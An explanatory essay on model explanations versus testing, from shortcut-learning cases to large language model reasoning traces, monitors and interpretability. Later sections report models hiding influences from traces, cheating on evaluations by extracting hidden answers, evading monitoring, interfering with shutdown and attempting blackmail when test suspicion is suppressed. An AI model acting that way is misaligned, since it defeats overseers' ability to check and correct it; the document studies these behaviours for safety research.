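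Some invented figures show how a test can prefer the dangerous model. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the second figure, but the test contains only people who had the usual care. Count a death as 1 and a survival as 0, and score each prediction by its squared distance from the outcome. A model that predicts 5% for every asthmatic has an average error of

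0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

A model that predicts 20% has an average error of 0.07, so it looks worse. Testing on more patients wouldn't change this, and neither would testing at another hospital if its doctors also sent asthmatics to intensive care.

The 5% prediction is right for some purposes. Caruana (2017) says in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that a model with the asthma pattern is good for health insurers but needs repair before hospitals use it for admissions. An insurer presumably wants to know what happens to patients who get the usual care.

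A randomised trial could have exposed the fault, because the hospital would have acted on the model's advice. But asthmatics would have had to die for the trial to expose it, and a trial with few asthmatics might have missed it.

Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 of the project's patients to train a readable model of the same kind as the explainable boosting machine in the previous section. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can remove the model's term for such a factor or redraw its curve.

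### Shortcuts in pictures

Nobody can read an image classifier this way, so researchers have looked for its shortcuts with post hoc explanations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, the two were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.60% and 80.45%.

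The researchers explained individual decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through a model and divides it among the pixels. The important pixels for the network were on the horse and rider, but those for the older classifier were often in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse in one of these photographs when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they added the tag to a picture of the car.

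*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants had overlooked the tag for many years. The scores were only a weak clue. The older classifier trailed the network by an average of 12 points across all 20 kinds of object, so its near-tie on horses might have looked suspicious. But it also matched the network on chairs and sofas, where nobody reported a tag.

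The deep network also used a shortcut. It needed square images, so the developers had padded the edges of photographs, and the network treated the plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the explanations by eye. They found it only after grouping large numbers of explanations by similarity, which revealed distinct strategies for recognising aeroplanes. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

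*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined models intended to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, copying a common way of building them. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital. Those with it came from a collection of 408 images, mostly taken from scientific publications and websites. A model could therefore score well by recognising which collection an image came from.

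An ordinary test gave the first clear evidence of this. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did models tested only on positive cases where a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

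The researchers needed explanations to find out what the models were using. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between sources. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between one positive and one negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect than the letters on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

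Testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. They also note that a model could use a patient's sex if more men than women had the disease at every hospital. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. The half of their performance that the models lost at other hospitals is solid evidence for part of that claim, but the study didn't measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

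It's also unclear how many explanations people need to see. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that a single image can be enough to expose a fault like the copyright tag. Janizek, in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), says a COVID-19 model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and the problems become clear only after looking at many. Both can be true, because one image is enough only if someone happens to pick the right one. In the same account, DeGrave says hospitals had probably used such models on patients rarely or never.

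### Models that tie in testing

In the town described earlier, the members of an ethnic minority are exactly the people who live in one postcode. A bank could use a model that subtracts 2 points for belonging to the minority or one that subtracts 2 points for living in the postcode, and no test on the town's records can tell the two apart. But when a member of the minority moves to another postcode, only the model that uses ethnicity still subtracts 2 points.

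D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained groups of models on the same data in the same way, changing only random choices such as the starting values of the parameters. The models in each group scored almost the same on held-out data but often differed much more under unfamiliar conditions. Image classifiers, for instance, varied in how well they handled pixelated photographs. Models that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

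A buyer therefore can't tell from a good score which of many possible models they have. DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of models because random variation in training can produce a range of models from the same instructions, as Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports.

An accurate explanation can help here. Anyone who reads the two bank formulas can see which one uses ethnicity. But a test could also tell them apart, if the bank thought to invent a minority applicant with a different postcode.

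### What can a clean record prove?

Even a test under realistic conditions has limits. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p and passes n independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

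The limit is much weaker for small groups. If 2% of patients have asthma, 3,000 trials include about 60 of them. Having no failures among those 60 rules out only failure rates above about 5% for patients with asthma.

For rare but fatal failures, the number of trials becomes enormous. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked this out for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no more dangerous, its makers would need

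3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than just set a limit, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Road testing can still be useful despite these figures. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet would need to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury to show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. Larger fleets also cover the distance faster. But, as with the mammography software, an update can make the old results less informative. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in trials as in use, which may not be true if it can recognise a test.

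An explanation may help engineers choose where to drive their test miles, though it doesn't add to the total. If they learned that a car relied on road markings to find its lane, they could test it on snow-covered roads instead of waiting to encounter snow by chance.

### When an attacker picks the inputs

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a system fails on inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker chooses her inputs deliberately, so the bound doesn't apply to how often she will succeed.

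Suppose a card issuer's fraud detector has a flaw that makes it approve any payment of exactly £317.42, and that one ordinary payment in 50,000 is for that amount. A random test of 3,000 payments has a 94% chance of containing no payment for that amount. A test of a million payments would include about 20 and might show that the flaw affects 1 payment in 50,000. That figure would be correct for ordinary payments, but a thief who knew about the flaw could make every payment for £317.42 and have them all approved.

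More random trials therefore can't solve the problem. The issuer can hire people to attack the detector, but a better attacker may succeed where they failed, as Athalye and colleagues did with the defences they broke. An owner can calculate the worst case instead only if the model is as simple as the loan formula.

### Can explanations find faults that nobody suspects?

The copyright tag and the X-ray letters are cases where explanation succeeded, and researchers don't usually publish cases where it revealed nothing. More systematic experiments have been less encouraging.

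Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working back. This erases what the network learned, so its explanations should change. Plain gradients did change, but the maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly did, and they looked much like the output of a program that traces the edges in a picture. Such a map can look convincing because it outlines the object, but it can't reveal a shortcut if it is nearly the same whatever the network has learned.

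Passing this check is weak evidence that a method works, and the check is more useful for raising doubts about a method than for choosing the best one. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in 2023 that maps of meaningless noise pass it easily. They also showed that randomising only the later layers leaves many of the strongest signals in place, so a good method's maps should change only partly.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues directly tested whether explanations help users find faults in a model. They added artificial signals, such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to sets of images and trained models that demonstrably relied on those signals. They then tried three kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, in cases where the user didn't know which signal to look for. The methods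 were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as the blur. Feature attributions also sometimes highlighted a signal in models that didn't rely on it.

Blur is a realistic example. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to pick up only one kind of cue. If such a network can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, that cue is a possible shortcut. The researchers found possible shortcuts based on image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections that medical professionals had put together. A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affect a model's output, so it is badly suited to finding a cue that covers the whole picture. But the researchers had to suspect sharpness and contrast before they could build networks to detect them.

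In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied methods whose scores add up to the model's prediction minus a baseline, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. They proved that for reasonably flexible models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly.

Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone. Both give an applicant with an income of 4 a score of 2.0, and both have an average score of 1.5, so the SHAP share for her income is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 at each bank. At an income of 4.4, her score would rise to 2.2 at the first bank but fall to 1.8 at the second, which treats that income as a sign of fraud. The share is correct at both banks, but it doesn't show whether earning more would help her. She could find out by asking each bank for her score at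 the higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that once someone has a specific question about a model, running it on several inputs can work better than a complex attribution method.

The theorem is about what can happen with flexible models, so it doesn't mean that SHAP is useless in practice. Selbæk and Hammer, who rebuilt predictions from explanations of models trained on data in tables, also applied the same smoothing to the models' own predictions without using any explanation. This did worse than every explanation method they tested, so the explanations had contributed real information about the models. SHAP was slightly worse than simple curves of the average prediction when the features were independent, but better on real datasets, where features are usually related.

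People may still fail to use that information. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021), 400 French adults imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan, then answered two questions about how it would treat a different application. Those who saw no explanation got 0.78 right on average, and those who saw SHAP-style scores got 0.80. Those who saw a counterfactual did worse, at 0.56, perhaps because it drew their attention to only two features. Those who saw a readable points system got 1.22, though it came from a different model than the other explanations did. The participants weren't experts and saw only one decision, so the result applies more to refused applicants than to engineers looking for faults.

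### Explain first, then test

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how the horse was responding to his questioners' facial expressions. When he couldn't see the questioner's face, he couldn't answer. Hiding the face was a performance test, and it required no theory of how a horse thinks. But thousands more questions asked face to face would not have revealed the shortcut, so someone had to suspect that the horse was using the face before they could design the right test.

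In the best work with explanations, the explanation suggests a possible fault and researchers then test for it. A heatmap highlighted the copyright tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a car. Saliency maps highlighted the letters on the X-rays, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped them. In both cases, the evidence came from changing the input and measuring the result. If the explanation had been wrong, the researchers would have wasted a little time on the test but not drawn a false conclusion. This method protects people from false alarms but not from faults that the explanation misses, so an explanation that shows no fault is a bad reason to skip other tests.

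In the asthma case, the readable rule led the researchers to suspect that the neural networks had the same fault. They assumed so without checking, but they could have added asthma to the records of several hundred patients, changed nothing else, and compared each network's predictions before and after. A fall in predicted risk would have confirmed the suspicion. If the risk hadn't changed or had risen, they could have dropped that objection to the networks. This test needs only the networks' outputs, but without a clue such as the rule, nobody would have had a reason to choose asthma from the 46 features.

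*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests a second test, which checks the cause by adding a feature for the intensive treatment that asthmatics received and retraining the model. If the treatment explains their survival, asthma should now appear to raise the risk. The hospital couldn't keep this feature in its admissions model, because a doctor deciding whether to admit someone doesn't yet know what care they will get.

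Other suspicions may turn out to be wrong. Caruana and colleagues' readable model also showed a jump in risk at about age 86. The jump might have arisen because doctors treated patients over 85 differently, or it might have been an accident of the sample. The researchers suggested training the model on other patients to see whether the jump reappeared. They also warned against reading any of the curves as evidence of causes, since a curve can change when someone adds or removes a related feature.

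After tests confirm the asthma fault, the hospital still has to decide how much risk the model should assign to asthma. Doctors can't work this out from the records if almost every asthmatic received intensive care, so they would have to use their judgement. The repaired model would probably also score slightly worse on the original test, so a hospital that chose its software by that score would pick the faulty version, which sends asthmatics home.

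## How does the dispute change with large language models?

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring formula with a large language model that reads each application, including the loan officer's notes, and recommends a decision. The model can produce as many reasons as anyone asks for, but nobody can check them by reading its billions of weights.

The two main sources of information about why a large language model gave an answer are its reasoning trace, which companies usually call a chain of thought, and its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a model's internals how it reaches its outputs. A trace is easy to read but may be incomplete. The activations leave nothing out, but people need special tools to interpret them, and those tools can be wrong.

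### How a trace can omit the reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it passes numbers through dozens of layers, and none of that calculation has to appear in the text. If the officer's note says "I'd approve this one", the note can sway the decision even though the trace discusses only income and debts. Training mostly rewards the model for a good answer, not for listing everything that influenced it.

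Reasoning traces do affect answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment using questions for which three models included a particular item in over 99% of their answers. When researchers inserted text into the traces to steer the models away from that item, it appeared in fewer than 15% of the Qwen models' answers and in about 26% or 44% of DeepSeek-R1's, depending on the kind of text. But a trace that affects an answer can still omit other influences on that answer.

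*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured such omissions in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers added misleading hints to questions and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The traces contained a reference to the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for the final answers alone.

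The 88% overstates how often traces admit using a hint, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a trace can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. *Lie to Me* (2026) was stricter, counting a trace only if AI judges found that it used the hint as a reason for the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) likewise separates hints that a trace merely mentions from those that influence a step in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also looked for traces that admitted using the hint. They found an admission in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The studies used different models and hints, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole gap between these figures and the 88%.

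New designs could leave more of a model's reasoning out of its written trace. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses looped transformers. These run the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more calculation without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning.

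### Why companies hide raw traces

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of each reasoning trace. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw traces. Anthropic published raw traces for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but warned that people might use them to find ways around the model's safeguards. For its next models, it summarised the longest traces, about 5% of them, and showed the rest in full.

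The competitive worry is about a form of model extraction, in which a rival trains its own model on the traces. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 8 out of 30 to 15. Miura and colleagues needed millions of queries to copy an image classifier, although they were aiming for a close copy. The *s1* scores compare the same model before and after training, so they don't show how much the traces added beyond Gemini's final answers.

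Hiding the traces only partly solves the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Like the attackers who ran LIME on a service without explanations, these companies could get a substitute for what Anthropic withheld.

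Users also lose information when they see only a summary of the trace. In the hint experiment, only the trace mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, and a summary might leave it out. A company can reduce that loss by giving raw traces to outside evaluators. OpenAI did this in June 2026 for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, but OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

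### What happens when training grades the trace?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's reasoning traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A developer might therefore want to penalise bad reasoning during training, but this can remove the evidence of misbehaviour from the traces.

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 point if a grader finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning trace. If honest work passes 40% of the time, honest work earns an average of 0.4 points. Cheating always passes, but it earns 0 points if the plan is in the trace and 1 point if it isn't. Training makes the model do more of whatever earns the most points, so the penalty favours cheating without writing down the plan.

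OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders see reasoning traces. OpenAI found in 2026 that this had happened in some of the training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of information in the traces, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The review adds that Anthropic had exposed traces to graders in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. These accidents suggest that a little grading needn't ruin a trace, but they are weak evidence about the effects of extensive grading.

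Traces have become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model has more control over what it writes in its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. The company concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

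The same document describes Astra as better aligned, meaning it more reliably does what its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging system relied partly on traces, some of the drop could be because Astra's traces reveal less. METR had warned in June that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection.

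On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model earns rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, though OpenAI treats this as a goal it hasn't reached. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed rules: automated graders shouldn't see traces, and developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their models do, track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.

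The rule about graders protects traces from one known pressure. It wouldn't undo the effect of an architecture that does more of its work between tokens, so developers also have to measure how informative traces remain. OpenAI has released test sets and code for this, and has added results for older models to those models' system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company takes these measurements both during training and before deployment.

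### Can developers rely on tests instead?

Tests of language models have developed their own problems, and explanations helped to reveal some of them. So measuring behaviour may not be the safer choice, even if traces are becoming less informative.

One problem is that a model may recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell evaluations from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that a model can distinguish the two, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

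Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic checked whether the model behaved better when it suspected a test. During safety tests, the model sometimes wrote that it thought someone was testing it. For the system card, researchers suppressed internal patterns related to fake or suspicious content that had grown stronger during training. Bad behaviour then increased moderately in some tests, although Anthropic reported that the model still did no worse than its predecessors. Researchers could see the model's suspicion in its own text, and internal analysis helped them estimate how much that suspicion had improved the results.

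A second problem is cheating. METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
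| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Evaluators can find that kind of cheating by checking what a model did, but METR also had the raw traces and doesn't say how much they helped. Knowing that a model cheated doesn't show how well it would have done otherwise. To measure that, METR needs tasks that are harder to exploit and possibly clearer instructions, because it thinks the wording of a task affects how often models cheat.

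The test itself can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in software and runs automatic checks on their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Engineers found these flaws by examining the problems and their checks, without needing insight into any model.

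The same audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and a trace helped show this. One problem could be passed only by using a parameter name that was not in the instructions. GPT-5.2 used the right name, and its trace referred to the release notes of the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but another OpenAI audit that year found faulty tasks in it too.

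Sometimes a fault first appears in use, before any test or explanation reveals it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began to use it, ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and later restored limited use.

### The dispute over looking inside

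The case for internal analysis is strongest when a model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers need something like a brain scan for AI and sets a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He compares internal analysis to a test set that a model hasn't trained on. Ordinary safety training may teach a model to look well behaved, but an internal check could stay independent as long as nobody trains the model to pass it.

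Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reply in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that more than a decade of effort has produced little of practical use. They think a large model may be too complex for any account of its mechanism to be both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would likewise rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activity. They therefore accept looking inside a model but object to explaining it from its smallest parts upwards.

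Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doesn't expect either interpretability or behavioural tests to detect deception reliably (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). Current interpretability tools miss part of what a model represents, so a search that finds no sign of deception can't show that there is none. A capable deceptive model could also pass behavioural tests. He recommends using both methods, along with other safeguards, because they may fail in different ways.

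Nanda's argument seems the most convincing of the three. It also makes Amodei's goal look too ambitious, because "most problems" is hard to verify when nobody knows how many problems a model has. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that progress has been slow, but a tool can be useful without explaining the whole model.

Google DeepMind's researchers tested the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool described earlier, by using it to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations much like the bank's loan formula, did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

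*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) went further and proposed judging methods by progress on practical tasks, starting with the simplest method that might work. The team had already investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism during a test. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but the traces suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. As with the X-ray letters, researchers used an explanation to identify a possible cause and tested it by changing the input, this time without analysing activations.

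### Reading words the model hasn't written

A newer tool from Anthropic is easier to use than a sparse autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It uses gradients to find which words a model's current activity makes it more likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

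J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the model's activity in that layer at position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is its activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. They average over 1,000 prompts to remove what is peculiar to any one of them. To read the activity at some point, they multiply it by J_ℓ and use the model's own last step to turn the result into a score for each word.

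Suppose raising one activation by 1 increases the score for "fake" by 3 on average and lowers the score for "recipe" by 1. An activation of 2 adds 6 to "fake" and subtracts 2 from "recipe". The lens adds up the effects of all the activations and lists the highest-scoring words, including some that the model may never write.

The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The patterns the lens finds play a similar role. Only about 25 are typically active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in activity. But when researchers suppress them, the model struggles with complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a walkthrough by outsiders, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start towards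 independent confirmation.

The researchers returned to the question of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well because it recognises tests. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then suppressed the patterns for words that suggest an artificial situation and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

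By the rule of three, 180 independent runs without blackmail would rule out rates above about 1.7%. But that limit applies only when the model is free to suspect a test. When that suspicion was suppressed, the model resorted to blackmail in 7% of runs. Suppressing patterns may also disturb a model in other ways, so 7% isn't a reliable forecast for real use. The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, which suggests that suspicion wasn't the only reason for its good behaviour.

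The lens also helps to interpret a test in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. When the model searched for news about interpretability research, the testers returned invented reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team, and the model left these out of its answer. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the reports, so the model had apparently taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. That suspicion would explain the omission, which could otherwise look like a cover-up, but it doesn't excuse the model for also making up some progress in the field.

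Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model. It reads only concepts that fit in a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. A list containing "blackmail" could mean that the model is considering blackmail or that it has noticed the temptation and rejected it. Well-practised behaviour may also bypass the patterns that the lens reads.

### Has internal analysis beaten simpler methods?

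Internal analysis has not consistently beaten simple behavioural methods in direct comparisons, and many studies don't make the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator 18 claims to check about a model's reasoning in six transcripts. On four of the six, it did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with a more resource-intensive tool that describes activations in sentences. But no version of the investigator worked from the transcripts alone, so it is unclear how much the internal tools helped. The researchers also took the correct answers from earlier work with the second tool, which gave it an advantage.

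Advocates of internal analysis often cite an earlier experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. However, searching the training data helped greatly, so the result shows the value of access more than the value of reading activations.

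*AuditBench* (2026) compares the methods more directly. It built 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't admit to when asked, and gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and examined its replies. Researchers had planted these faults, so the ranking could differ for a model that had learned to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

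Internal methods have a clearer advantage in needing less computation. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) used probes to detect misuse. Existing simple probes performed poorly on long inputs, so the researchers designed new kinds. A probe reuses activations the model has already calculated, so it needs far less computation than having a second language model read every conversation. The researchers got the best balance of accuracy and computation by running probes first and sending uncertain cases to the second model. A probe can flag a request without helping anyone understand why, so this result supports using internals for detection more than it supports explanation.

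Better evidence may come from outside evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. One is Goodfire, an interpretability company that will analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training. If Goodfire gave all its investigators the transcripts but only half of them its interpretability tools, it could measure how much the tools help with models that nobody has deliberately corrupted.
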